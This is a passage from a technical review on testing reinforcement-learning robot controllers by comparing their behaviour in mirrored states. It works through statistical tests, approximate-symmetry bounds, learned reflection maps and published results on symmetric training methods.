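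In the highway experiment, comparing actions missed faults. Eniser and colleagues tested an oracle that checked only whether the controller's first action differed between the harder state and the easier one. Under fixed random numbers, it found an average of 40.3 true faults, while comparing whether the runs ended in a crash found 71.2. In the cases it missed, the controller took the same first action in both states and made its mistake later. The 40.3 figure excludes the action comparison's false alarms.

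The action gap is best for screening states, and the return gap is best for judging the controller. Computing an action gap takes two evaluations of the network, whereas a 500-step run takes 500 evaluations and a physics simulation. A tester can therefore compute the action gap for every state in a long recording, then run simulations from the states with the largest gaps first. This helps find faults, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are because the chosen states are not typical. That estimate requires a random sample of states, including ones with small action gaps.

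### The mirrored controller as a control run

When the controller π fails from M(s), a tester can check whether success was possible by running the mirrored controller πᴹ from the same state in the same simulator. If πᴹ succeeds, at least one controller can handle the state. This check is a deduction from the definition of πᴹ, not an established procedure.

It has an advantage over the argument from equal values. Whatever πᴹ earns from M(s) is a return that some controller has achieved there, so

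V*(M(s)) − V(M(s); π) ≥ V(M(s); πᴹ) − V(M(s); π).

This inequality holds even if the robot isn't perfectly symmetric or the reflection map contains a mistake. We expect πᴹ to succeed because of symmetry, but once it has succeeded, the conclusion doesn't depend on symmetry.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) describes the closest published method, which compares a controller with other versions of it saved during training. A state is a bug if any of these versions does better from it. The method also switches between saved versions within a single run, because a version that never reaches the goal may still handle part of the route well. The mirrored controller is another version to compare against, and it requires no extra training or saved versions.

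If the network inside πᴹ has memory, it should start with the memory recorded at s, because it receives observations that look just like those of the original run. Only the controller under test needs the rebuilt memory.

If πᴹ also fails from M(s), the tester shouldn't count that state against π. One such failure may be due to simulator noise, but if the failures recur, the tester should recheck the map and the model.

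### A worked test

Suppose a tester records a humanoid's ordinary runs in a simulator with some random noise and picks 500 states at random from the successful ones. A run passes if the robot stays up for another 500 steps. The tester runs the controller once from each state and once from its mirror image, with these results:

| | Passes from M(s) | Falls from M(s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes from s | 395 | 95 | 490 |
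| Falls from s | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The pass rate drops from 98 per cent to 80 per cent. The 400 pairs with the same result on both sides say nothing about which side is worse. What matters is the other 100, of which the mirrored state lost 95 and gained 5. If the controller handled both sides equally well, each of these pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. A hundred tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 95 is nine standard deviations too many. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the square of this number:

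(95 − 5)² / (95 + 5) = 81

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only about one time in 20, and a value of 81 practically never. The size of the drop is more informative. With 500 independent pairs, a drop of 18 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.6 points either way.

The tester then starts πᴹ from the mirrored states of the 95 pairs in which the controller passed from s but fell from M(s). If πᴹ passes from 93 of these states, those 93 were solvable, and the tester needs to examine the other two further.

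#### Why the original states need a second run

Running the controller again from s is useful even though the recorded runs succeeded, because some of them may have succeeded through luck. Suppose an equivariant controller passes 80 per cent of the time from every state. If the tester selects states from runs that passed, the recorded pass rate is 100 per cent by construction, while the pass rate from the mirrored states is 80 per cent. The controller would appear to be 20 points worse from the mirrored states although it treats both sides identically. Running it again from the original states with fresh noise gives 80 per cent there too.

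In the worked test, using the recorded successes would have raised the apparent drop from 18 to 20 points and left no pairs in which the mirrored state did better. If the simulator and controller are both deterministic, the second run repeats the recorded one, so the problem doesn't arise.

#### States from the same run

States from the same run are not independent. Two states 0.008 seconds apart are almost identical, so a controller that falls from the mirror image of one will probably fall from the mirror image of the other. If all 500 states came from a single run, the test would cover only one stretch of running.

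Suppose instead that the tester took ten states from each of 50 runs, and that the differences between original and mirrored results have a correlation of 0.5 within each run. The variance of the average then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 pairs give about as much information as 91 independent pairs. The confidence interval widens to about 8.4 points either way, and the test statistic falls to roughly 15. The drop is still clear, but the test could no longer clearly detect a drop of 5 points.

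Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so a simple solution is to take one state from each run. A tester who wants to use more states can resample whole runs by drawing 50 runs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and computing the drop. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a spread of results that shows how uncertain the drop is. Eniser and colleagues instead limited near-duplicates by adding a state to their collection only if it was far enough from every state already there. This makes a search for faults more varied, but it gives rare states more weight than they have in ordinary running.

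Testing one controller in many states shows only how that controller behaves. To support a claim about a training method, the tester needs to test several controllers trained with different random seeds, because one may happen to favour its left side and another its right.

#### Which individual states are faults

In a noisy simulator, a single fall from M(s) doesn't prove that M(s) is a bug, since even a good controller can fall by chance. Eniser and colleagues therefore estimated failure probabilities from 50 runs per state. They also tried a quicker method that compares single runs under fixed random numbers. For the moon lander, 98 per cent of the bugs this method reported were also bugs according to the estimated probabilities.

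Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, compared returns instead of crashes. They ran the controller N times from each of the two states, paired the runs, and reported a bug only if the return from the easier state was lower in every pair. If the controller handles a mirrored state as well as the original, the mirrored run has at most an even chance of a lower return in each pair, so the probability of a false report is at most 1 in 2ᴺ. With ten pairs per state, that limit is 1 in 1,024, or about one false report per 1,000 states tested.

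The rule is strict, however. If the mirrored state does worse in 90 per cent of pairs, it does worse in all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, so the tester misses the bug the other 65 per cent of the time. Averaging the ten differences would detect more of these cases.

### Equally bad on both sides

A controller that falls from both s and M(s) has a return gap of zero, and so does one that limps slowly from both, because the two shortfalls cancel. An equivariant controller has a return gap of zero everywhere, however poor it is. Gross and colleagues likewise say that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct.

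Starting from successful runs hides this problem, because the test then leaves out any state in which the controller always falls. The tester should therefore report the ordinary pass rate along with the gap. Comparing mirrored pairs reveals a drop from 98 to 80 per cent, but it misses a different fault, in which the pass rate is a steady 40 per cent on both sides.

Other controllers can reveal some failures that comparing the two mirrored states misses. Eisenhut and colleagues record the best known cost for each state and use the dominance function to extend it to related states. For a mirrored pair, the best return any controller has achieved from either state is a lower bound on the best possible return from each. Suppose the finished controller gets 900 from both s and M(s), but a version saved earlier in training averaged 2,600 from s. The return gap is zero, but the finished controller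 is at least 1,700 below the best possible return in both states.

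## When the environment is only roughly symmetric

In older versions of Gymnasium's planar walker, the two feet don't grip the ground equally. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, gives the old friction coefficients as 1.9 for the left foot and 0.9 for the right. In the new version, both are 1.9.

A foot starts to slide when the horizontal force on it exceeds its friction coefficient times the load pressing it down. Suppose the older walker pushes off with its left foot, using a horizontal force 1.2 times the load, and the foot holds. In the mirrored state, the right foot has to make the same push, but it slides. If the walker then falls, the cause may be the right foot's lower friction rather than the controller.

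This kind of asymmetry is easy to miss because every number in the state still swaps correctly and the masses match. Comparing single simulator steps reveals the difference only if a foot is on the ground and pushing hard enough that it would slide on one side of the body but not the other. The best gait for such a body may also be lopsided, in which case an action gap does not indicate a flaw.

Motors that were identical when new can also differ. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes a humanoid whose rusty left arm has the same range of motion as the right but needs more torque. Suppose rust doubles the torque needed at the left shoulder, and each shoulder motor can produce at most 40 newton metres. A throw that takes 15 newton metres with the right arm takes 30 with the left, so the mirrored state is still solvable, but with a different action. A throw that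 takes 30 with the right arm would need 60 with the left, which the motor can't produce.

The surroundings can also favour one side. On ground that slopes down to the robot's left by five degrees, gravity pulls it sideways with an acceleration of about 0.86 m/s². If the tester reflects only the robot, this pull still points left when it should point right. Some tasks are also one-sided by design. A robot that runs anticlockwise round a circular track always turns left, so if the tester reflects the robot but not the track, the robot leans out of the bend.

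### How much the guarantee weakens

If the symmetry is only approximate, a state and its mirror image may have different values. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and reflecting the state and action changes the reward by at most e_r. Let e_p be the corresponding limit for transitions, measured in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of next states.

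Let D be the largest value of |V*(s) − V*(M(s))| over all states. Looking one step ahead gives

D ≤ e_r + γ e_p Rmax/(1 − γ) + γD.

The first term covers the difference in immediate reward. The second covers the mismatch in transitions, which can at worst cost the full range of possible values, Rmax/(1 − γ). The third is there because even two next states that are exact mirror images may differ in value by up to D. Solving for D gives

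|V*(s) − V*(M(s))| ≤ (e_r + γ e_p Rmax/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, all values lie between 0 and 100. If e_r and e_p are both 0.01, the bound is (0.01 + 0.99)/0.01 = 100, so a mismatch of one per cent makes the bound uninformative. Reducing it to 1 would require an e_p of about one in 10,000, even with identical rewards.

The bound is loose because it assumes the worst mismatch at every step and the worst possible consequence of each mismatch. It is even less useful in a deterministic simulator, because total variation counts two next states as completely different even when they are nearly identical. The slightest asymmetry therefore makes e_p equal to 1.

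For a mirrored-state test, the controller's shortfall in M(s) is now at least the return gap minus this bound. If the bound is 100, no return gap can prove a fault. The control run with the mirrored controller is a better safeguard, because a success there is valid evidence however large e_p is. A failure there doesn't settle whether the original controller is at fault. With the rusty arm, for instance, the mirrored controller would apply 15 newton metres where 30 were needed.

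### Correcting the map

If the asymmetry is constant, a tester can build it into the reflection map. For the rusty shoulder, the map would double the torque when it moves an action from right to left and halve it in the other direction.

Abreu and colleagues developed a training method, Adaptive Symmetry Learning (ASL), that estimates such corrections. They tested it on a simulated ant with four legs and eight motors. Four reflections and three rotations map an undamaged ant's body onto itself. The ant had to move towards one of eight goals, spaced 45 degrees apart, without turning its body by more than 25 degrees.

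They compared plain PPO with three versions that also penalise the controller for departing from the symmetric action. Two of these, MSL and PSL, always use the map for a perfectly symmetric ant. ASL fits a straight line, a′ = m·a + b, to the actions of each pair of corresponding motors and updates it throughout training. Each figure in the table is the highest average return over a short stretch of training, across 12 controllers.

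| Disturbance | PPO alone | MSL (fixed map) | PSL (fixed map) | ASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 892 | 2,082 | 2,157 | 2,183 (fitting off) |
| Actions scaled by 0.65 to 1.35 | 891 | 1,975 | 2,049 | 2,180 |
| Actions scaled by 0.30 to 1.70 | 920 | 1,149 | 1,448 | 1,705 |
| Two heavier feet | 449 | 1,265 | 1,160 | 1,689 |
| Ground tilted by 5 degrees | 764 | 1,442 | 1,658 | 1,333 |

For the scaled motors, Abreu and colleagues could compare the fitted map with the correct one. If one motor's actions are multiplied by 0.65 and its partner's by 0.85, the partner needs an action 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76, times as large. Over all pairs, fitting reduced the average error in these ratios from 0.282 to 0.031 with the milder scaling and from 0.503 to 0.128 with the stronger one.

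With heavier feet, ASL beat the fixed maps by 3 to 46 per cent over six versions of the task. When the ant could practise with only four of the eight goals, the lead was 37 to 65 per cent. Part of ASL's advantage may not come from the fitted map, because ASL also differs from the other methods in ways such as ignoring states close to their own mirror image. On an undamaged ant that practised with only two goals, ASL reached 2,580 with fitting switched off, compared with 2,078 for MSL and 2,040 for PSL.

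Even the fixed maps, which were wrong for every disturbed ant, did better than plain PPO in all these tests. A rough map can help in training because the controller still learns from the reward and can depart from the symmetric action when a different action gets more reward. A test has no reward to correct for the map's errors, so it needs a more accurate map.

A tester should also depart from ASL by fitting the map to the simulator, searching for the action in M(s) that leads to the mirror image of the next state. ASL fits the map to the controller's own actions. If a controller habitually underused its left legs, weak left legs would be normal in the resulting map, and the action gap would shrink.

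### When the mirrored state never occurs

On tilted ground, ASL came first in two of six versions and PSL in the other four. Abreu and colleagues suggest that the difference between walking uphill and downhill may be too complicated for a straight line to describe, or that constantly adjusting the map may have cancelled out the benefit.

The slope also raises a more basic problem. The ant can't turn far, so the same two feet are always uphill, but most of its reflections and rotations would put other feet there. The exception is a reflection in the vertical plane that runs straight up and down the hill. A left-right test is therefore still valid for a robot that faces directly uphill, but not for one that walks across the slope.

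If the observations revealed the slope, the mirrored observations would describe a hill the ant never meets. Abreu and colleagues argue that a symmetry penalty would then be of little use, so they hid the slope by tilting gravity instead of the ground. The ant's measured roll and pitch therefore didn't reveal it. The controller could then apply what it had learned in one direction to the others, although the mirrored action was only roughly right.

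### Reflecting the asymmetry too

In a simulator, the tester can often restore exact symmetry by reflecting whatever breaks it. A slope down to the left becomes a slope down to the right, and an anticlockwise track becomes a clockwise one. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with faults in *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning*. When a four-legged robot with a failed left front knee is mirrored, the failed knee becomes the right front one.

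Neither damaged robot is symmetric, but the two match each other. If P_L and r_L describe the robot with the left fault, and P_R and r_R the one with the right fault, then

P_R(M(s′) | M(s), M(a)) = P_L(s′ | s, a)

r_R(M(s), M(a)) = r_L(s, a).

The earlier argument about values also applies to the two robots, so the best return from s with the left fault equals the best return from M(s) with the right fault. In effect, the fault becomes part of the state, as a goal does.

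Bao and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with faults in its left front leg, or with a load of 30 to 40 kg over that leg, and used reflected data to cover the other three legs. They did the same for the humanoid G1, with faults in the left hip or 40 to 50 kg on the left shoulder. The controllers did about as well as controllers trained with every fault in the simulator.

This worked only for controllers with memory, because the observations don't include which joint has failed. A controller trained only on faults in one leg can treat that leg as the faulty one. Once the fault could be in any leg, controllers without memory did worse, even on faults they had trained on, and took short, cautious steps. Controllers with memory could infer the fault from the robot's recent movement. In a mirrored-state test, such a controller needs its memory rebuilt from the reflected history,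 or it will start by compensating for the wrong leg.

The same repair works for the older walker. Swapping the two friction coefficients in the model file makes the mirrored state exactly as solvable as the original. But the controller then runs on a body with a slippery left foot, and a fall in this test matters less if the robot it is meant for always has a slippery right foot. Mirroring the fault is more informative when either side could fail in use, as with a robot's knees.

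### A symmetry that fails for walking

Reversing a state in time keeps all the positions and changes the sign of every velocity. A tester might mistake this for a valid reflection map, because doing it twice restores the original state and it never puts a foot through the floor.

Barkley, Zhang and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning*, define the symmetry for MDPs. Write B(s) for s with its velocities reversed, and suppose, as they do for simplicity, that the action stays the same. Then

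P(B(s) | B(s′), a) = P(s′ | s, a).

The symmetry requires that if action *a* takes the system from s to s′, it also takes the system from the reversed s′ back to the reversed s. This holds for a frictionless pendulum but not for a sliding box. Suppose friction slows a box from 2 to 1.5 m/s in a tenth of a second. If the box then started at 1.5 m/s in the opposite direction, the symmetry would require it to speed up to 2 m/s, but friction would slow it to 1 m/s. Footfalls also break the symmetry, because a foot loses energy when it hits the ground and doesn't get it back.

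Even without friction, reversal doesn't preserve values. If a pole is swinging up towards its balancing point, the reversed pole is swinging away from it. The equation guarantees that the pole can return to where it came from, but the reward may lie in the other direction. Barkley and colleagues therefore calculate a new reward for each reversed step instead of copying the old one.

Researchers added reversed steps to the training data of SAC controllers. On a frictionless cart-pole observed through images, the controller learned to swing the pole up with half as many real steps as it needed without the reversed ones. On a two-legged walker, it needed twice as many real steps to learn to stand, and it never mastered running. Standing and running both involve hard contact with the ground, which made many of the reversed steps physically impossible.

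Reversed data helped in two tasks that break the symmetry. With friction raised to 2,000 times its normal value, the cart-pole still needed about 37 per cent fewer training steps, perhaps because a network given only images can't measure speed well enough to detect the energy lost to friction. A moon lander needed about 27 per cent fewer. A good landing is gentle, so the best controllers avoid most of the steps that can't be reversed. As with the ant, better training doesn't show that the map is accurate enough for a test.

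### Maps learned from data

Sometimes nobody can write the map down. For example, if a camera looks at a table from an angle, no simple rotation of the picture reproduces the effect of turning a drawer on the table. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns the map from recorded steps of a robot arm. It studies rotations on a tabletop rather than left-right reflections, but a tester with only camera images would face a similar problem.

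The method compresses each image to a short code, transforms the code, and turns the result back into an image. A similar network transforms the action. A third network is trained to distinguish transformed steps from recorded ones, and training adjusts the map until that network can't. Other penalties require that a zero rotation changes nothing, that a rotation and its opposite cancel out, and that two rotations in a row have the same effect as one rotation by their sum.

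Liu and colleagues then used the map in controllers trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Each controller computes an action for each of 16 rotated versions of the scene, rotates the actions back, and averages them, so a poor map makes the average worse. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Map | Drawer opening | Drawer closing | Cube dropping | Hammer lifting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
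| None | 71.4 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Hand-designed | 64.7 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| Learned (MIRROR) | 71.7 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.1 |

The hand-designed map did slightly worse on average than no map, mostly because it did worse on drawer opening. The difference in the averages is small compared with the variation between runs, and the hand-designed map did better on two of the four tasks. Two other maps that were learned averaged only about 71 per cent, so learning the map does not ensure a good one.

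The main limitation for a tester is that the data must already contain the variation that the map describes. Liu and colleagues warn that if every recording shows the scene in the same orientation, the learned map may end up changing almost nothing. A lopsided controller's own runs could cause the same problem, because they contain few of the mirrored states that the test needs. The "mirrored" state would then be almost identical to the original, so the controller would pass.

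## What trained controllers do in mirrored situations

Most evidence on how learned controllers behave in mirrored situations comes from research on training. Researchers build a task's symmetry into the training, then compare the resulting controller with one trained in the ordinary way. The ordinary controller is more interesting to a tester because nothing made it treat both sides alike.

### Three ways to build symmetry into training

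#### Mirrored data

For every step the robot takes, the training program adds its mirror image to the data:

(s, a, r, s′) → (M(s), M(a), r, M(s′))

In a symmetric environment, the simulator could have produced the mirrored copy of a step, so adding the copies doubles the program's data with almost no extra computation. SAC can use the copies directly because it can learn from stored steps taken by any controller. PPO can't, because its updates require actions chosen by the current controller, which may almost never take the mirrored action M(a) in the mirrored state M(s).

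PPO compares the controller it is adjusting with the one that collected the data. If π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, the comparison is the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

PPO then increases the average of min(ρA, ρ̄A). Here A is the action's advantage, which is positive if the action turned out better than usual, and ρ̄ is the ratio after PPO has limited it to a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For a mirrored step, the same formula gives

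ρ = π_new(M(a) | M(s)) / π_old(M(a) | M(s)).

Suppose a lopsided controller steps with its left foot in s with probability 0.5, but takes the matching right-foot step in M(s) with probability only 0.001. If the left-foot step turned out well, training should make the right-foot step more likely too. But once that probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.0012, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is 1.2, and PPO's objective doesn't increase if it rises further in the same update. If the left-foot step turned out badly and the right-foot probability has risen to 0.01, the ratio is 10. PPO doesn't limit the ratio in this case, so one mirrored step counts ten times as much as it should.

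Mittal and colleagues solve this by treating the mirrored steps as if the mirrored controller πᴹ had collected them. By definition, πᴹ takes M(a) in M(s) exactly as often as π takes a in s, so the ratio becomes

ρ = π_new(M(a) | M(s)) / π_old(a | s).

In the example, the corrected ratio starts at 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Training can keep raising the probability of a good right-foot step until it reaches 0.6, while a bad one has no effect because it is already rare. On the cart-pole, training was unstable with the original ratio, but all five runs with the corrected ratio converged steadily.

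The correction leaves out a factor that compares how often the controllers visit each state. Nobody can compute this factor for a robot. Mittal and colleagues found that they could ignore it if training began with a random network with small weights, but not if it began with a lopsided controller. Continuing to train a lopsided controller on mirrored data may therefore not reliably repair it.

*PhoneBot* uses the mirrored copies to train only the controller, not the network that predicts the controller's return. That network also receives measurements along the world's axes, and the program can't reflect these measurements without knowing the robot's heading.

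#### A penalty on the action gap

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu instead added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_PPO + w · average of ‖π(M(s)) − M(π(s))‖²

The squared action gap is averaged over the states the controller visits. The weight w determines how strongly training penalises the gap.

Mittal and colleagues found that a larger w reduced the gap but slowed learning, because the two terms pulled the network in different directions. They also note that, in practice, programs treat M(π(s)) as a fixed target, which earlier descriptions did not mention. The penalty therefore moves the action in the mirrored state towards the reflection of the action in the visited state, but not the other way round.

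#### Equivariant networks

The third method makes the network equivariant by forcing some of its weights to be equal. Consider a tiny network whose inputs are the left and right knee angles, l and r. Its two hidden units compute

h₁ = ReLU(w₁l + w₂r)

h₂ = ReLU(w₂l + w₁r),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both units use the same two weights, in opposite order, so exchanging the knee angles exchanges h₁ and h₂. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, for example, the angles 0.6 and 0.1 give hidden values of 1.1 and 0, and the angles 0.1 and 0.6 give 0 and 1.1.

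The output layer follows the same pattern:

left torque = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂

right torque = u₂h₁ + u₁h₂

When the two hidden values swap, the torques swap too. An input that changes sign under reflection, such as the angle that turns the head, enters the two hidden units with weights w and −w. The predicted return should be the same for a state and its mirror image, so it weights h₁ and h₂ equally.

*Symmetry-Aware RL Kick*, de Vries's 2025–26 bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, combines such patterns in a network that controls a humanoid with 22 joints. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 27 controlled joints. These networks have an action gap of zero in every state, even before training. The other two methods only encourage a small gap,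 mainly in the states that training covers, but they let the controller adapt to a robot whose two sides differ slightly.

#### How the methods compare

Researchers disagree about which method produces the best controllers. Abdolhosseini and colleagues found that the penalty often worked better than mirrored data for walking characters, and about as well as special networks. Mittal and colleagues compared the penalty with mirrored data on four tasks: balancing a cart-pole, climbing a box with a four-legged robot, pushing a cube with the same robot, and turning a cube with a three-fingered hand. Mirrored data gave the highest returns and the fastest learning, perhaps partly because of the corrected ratio.

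Equivariant networks did best in the two humanoid studies, though in the thesis their lead was small compared with the variation between training runs. In the thesis's main experiment, they kicked the ball close enough to the target in 72 per cent of attempts, against 65 per cent for controllers trained on mirrored data. Across three runs, the standard deviations were 8 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

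### Uneven gaits and unequal actions

*PhoneBot*, published in October 2026, is the most recent of these comparisons. It tested five controllers trained with mirrored data and five trained without it, each with its own random seed. In the final test, each controller had to make the simulated robot walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second for 20 seconds, with no noise, delays or pushes.

The controller receives a separate gait clock for each foot. *PhoneBot* had the robot walk twice with each controller, swapping the two clocks' starting values for the second walk. If the robot starts in a symmetric pose, this swap produces the mirrored starting state. *PhoneBot* then compared the joint angles from one walk with the mirror image of those from the other, leaving out the first second. The average differences of 0.254 radians without mirrored data and 0.003 radians with it come from this comparison.

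An equivariant controller would score zero on this comparison even if its steps were uneven, so the ordinary controllers' score of 0.254 shows that they treated the two sides differently. Some of them kept the left foot in front and carried most of the load on the right leg.

Mirrored data also reduced the relative difference in torque between the legs from 0.205 to 0.034, and the difference in mechanical power from 0.339 to 0.040. The ordinary controllers varied more from seed to seed. Some learned to lift the swinging foot, while others dragged it.

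The controllers trained with mirrored data also fell less often during training. But this compares two groups of controllers, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary controller fell more often from one side than from the other.

Nie and colleagues measured the action gap directly. They trained the G1 to follow velocity commands in four versions. The ordinary version used an established method called DreamWaQ, and one variant added the penalty on the action gap. The other two variants used an equivariant controller, one with an ordinary network to predict returns and the other with a network that gives mirrored states the same value. The actions are target joint angles, so the gap is in radians.

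| Version | Action gap (rad) | Difference between the sides half a cycle apart (rad) | Velocity error (cm/s) | Step lengths of the two feet (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.308 | 0.225 | 16.43 | 0.13 and 0.25 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.082 | 0.166 | 13.91 | 0.15 and 0.20 |
| Equivariant, ordinary value network | 0 | 0.092 | 11.06 | 0.18 and 0.21 |
| Equivariant, symmetric value network | 0 | 0.079 | 9.85 | 0.18 and 0.18 |

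The ordinary controller's gap of 0.308 radians is about 18 degrees, and the robot took steps nearly twice as long with one foot as with the other. It could still walk and roughly follow commands of up to 0.8 metres per second in each direction. Evidently, a robot can have a large action gap without falling in ordinary use.

The penalty reduced the action gap by almost three quarters but the unevenness of the gait by only about a quarter. In the third row, the action gap is exactly zero, yet one foot still takes longer steps than the other.

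Nie and colleagues also commanded the robot to walk from the centre of a floor in eight directions, including mirrored pairs such as forward-left and forward-right. The equivariant controllers' paths were roughly mirror images. The controller trained with the penalty tended to veer left, so it didn't do equally well on mirrored commands. On a real robot, the equivariant controller stayed within a marked lane, while the ordinary one strayed outside it.

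Nie and colleagues measured the action gap by comparing the network's outputs for original and reflected observations, so the figures don't show whether the robot would stay upright in a mirrored state.

### Success on one side and failure on the other

#### A robot arm on the unfamiliar side

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDuo*, tested robot arms that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards. In one experiment, a real arm learned to pick up a plush toy on the right and drop it into a bin on the left. The researchers then put the toy on the left and the bin on the right.

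The controllers were diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and turn them into an action over many small steps. The success rates below are percentages, each from 30 trials. For the last column, the researchers added five demonstrations from the mirrored side to the training data.

| Training | Familiar side | Mirrored side | Mirrored side after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
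| Ordinary | 83.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Mirrored data | 86.7 | 20.0 | 83.3 |
| Equivariant network | 76.7 | 0 | 73.3 |

The ordinary controller went from 25 successes to none on the mirrored side. With only 30 trials, its true success rate there could be as high as about 10 per cent, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The mirrored task was solvable, since another controller using the same arm succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (last column).

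This was not an exact mirrored state. The robot has no second arm to swap joint angles with, so reflecting the toy and the bin does not reflect the arm. The camera images aren't exact reflections either, because the robot's wrist looks right-handed in every real image but left-handed in a flipped one. Some of the failures may therefore be due to unfamiliar images.

In simulation, the images strongly affected success. On a task called Square, a diffusion policy trained with mirrored data succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts on the familiar side and 46 per cent on the mirrored side. Two techniques that make a controller less sensitive to irrelevant visual details raised these figures to 95 and 93 per cent. When the camera moved further back and more of the arm came into view, success on the mirrored side fell by about 30 percentage points.

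The equivariant network's score of zero is surprising, because such a network should do equally well on both sides. It also failed every mirrored attempt at Square in simulation, though it succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts on the familiar side. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the fresh random noise that a diffusion policy adds at every step, which breaks the symmetry of any single run.

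That explanation seems incomplete. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so reflecting it doesn't change its distribution. If each step were exactly equivariant, the mirrored action would be as likely on the mirrored side as the original action was on the familiar side. An exactly equivariant network should also gain nothing from mirrored demonstrations, because each one contains the same information as its original. But adding them raised success on the mirrored side from 0 to 54 per cent, so some other part of the system was probably not equivariant. A tester should therefore measure the action gap even when a network is supposed to be equivariant by construction.

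#### A humanoid that practised kicks on one side

In the experiment closest to a mirrored-state test, de Vries trained a simulated Booster K1 humanoid to kick a ball to a target. During training, the ball and the target were always on the robot's left. For the test, de Vries reflected the ranges of their positions, so that both were on the right. If the robot starts in a symmetric standing pose, reflecting the ball and the target reflects the whole starting state.

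A kick counted as a success if the ball stopped within one metre of the target, which was between 2.5 and 8.5 metres away. The thesis tested each controller 30,000 times on each side.

| Training | Success on the left (%) | Success on the right (%) | Average miss on the left (m) | Average miss on the right (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.58 | 15.28 | 1.01 | 3.42 |
| Mirrored data | 49.76 | 49.72 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
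| Equivariant network | 55.11 | 54.06 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The ordinary controller succeeded in about one of every seven attempts on the mirrored (right) side, a loss of nearly three quarters of its success rate, though the thesis's abstract describes it as failing completely there. The equivariant controller did almost equally well on both sides, so the right side can't have been much harder.

The equivariant controller should have the same success rate on both sides, but its two results differ by 1.05 points. With 30,000 independent trials on each side, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 100 such tests. The simulator or the test may have slightly favoured the left, which is worth checking. The difference is still tiny compared with the ordinary controller's drop of 40 points.

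The many trials make the figures precise for these three controllers, but each training method had only one run, so another ordinary controller might have done better or worse. The test also favored the symmetric methods, as de Vries acknowledges, because the ordinary controller had never started with a ball on its right.

#### Controllers with a favourite foot

De Vries's main experiment is more relevant to ordinary training, because the robot practised with targets on both sides. All three ordinary controllers still developed a strong preference for one leg. They kicked with that leg even when using the other one looked easier.

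This did not show up in the average scores. The ordinary controllers succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts, about the same rate as those trained on mirrored data. These figures combine both sides, so they can't show whether an ordinary controller did worse when the ball suited its weaker leg. The detours may have slowed the controller rather than made it less accurate.

De Vries suggests that early in training one leg succeeds first by chance, and the controller then gets most of its practice with that leg. Mittal and colleagues likewise report that an asymmetry tends to grow as training continues.

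Wang and colleagues found the same habit in their football-playing humanoid when they removed the penalty on the action gap from their full training method. The robot relied mostly on one foot. If the ball was on the other side, the robot first walked around it to line up its preferred foot, which took longer. With the penalty, it chose its foot according to the ball's position.

Each controller had two illustrative trials, one with the ball on the left and one with it on the right. These starting positions are close to mirror images, but one trial on each side can't establish a success rate. The robot still kicked the ball from its weaker side, so this is evidence of a slower solution from that side rather than a failure.

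#### Climbing in one direction

Controllers show a similar pattern under front-back reflection. Mittal and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to climb onto a box, and for most of the training it started each attempt facing the box. When it started facing away, which is the front-back mirror image, ordinary controllers usually turned the robot round first instead of climbing backwards. Hoeller and colleagues had already encountered forward-only climbing in 2023.

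Once the robot could climb, Mittal and colleagues started it at random headings. Every controller's performance collapsed at first. The controller trained on mirrored data recovered almost immediately because it could already climb in the mirrored directions and only had to learn the headings in between.

This comes close to a mirrored-state test during training, but it mixes the exact mirror image with many other headings. The controller trained on mirrored data also failed at first, so lopsidedness alone can't explain the initial collapse. The speed of recovery is better evidence that the other controllers lacked a skill this one had.

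Randomizing the robot's starting heading from the beginning of training didn't work as well. The robot learned to climb sideways, which failed on higher boxes. On the real ANYmal, the controller trained on mirrored data climbed boxes in front of it and behind it in nearly the same way, although the robot's two halves don't match perfectly.

#### A sideways pull

*Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain*, from 2022, describes one of the earlier cases, in which a four-legged robot withstood a sideways pull in one direction but fell under a pull in the other. The two situations are mirror images only if the legs were mirrored as well as the pull. A robot may survive a pull to the left just after its left feet land, and fall if the same pull comes while they are in the air. To rule out this difference in timing, the experimenter would have to reflect the robot's pose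 and velocities at the moment of the pull.

### How close the evidence comes to a mirrored-state test

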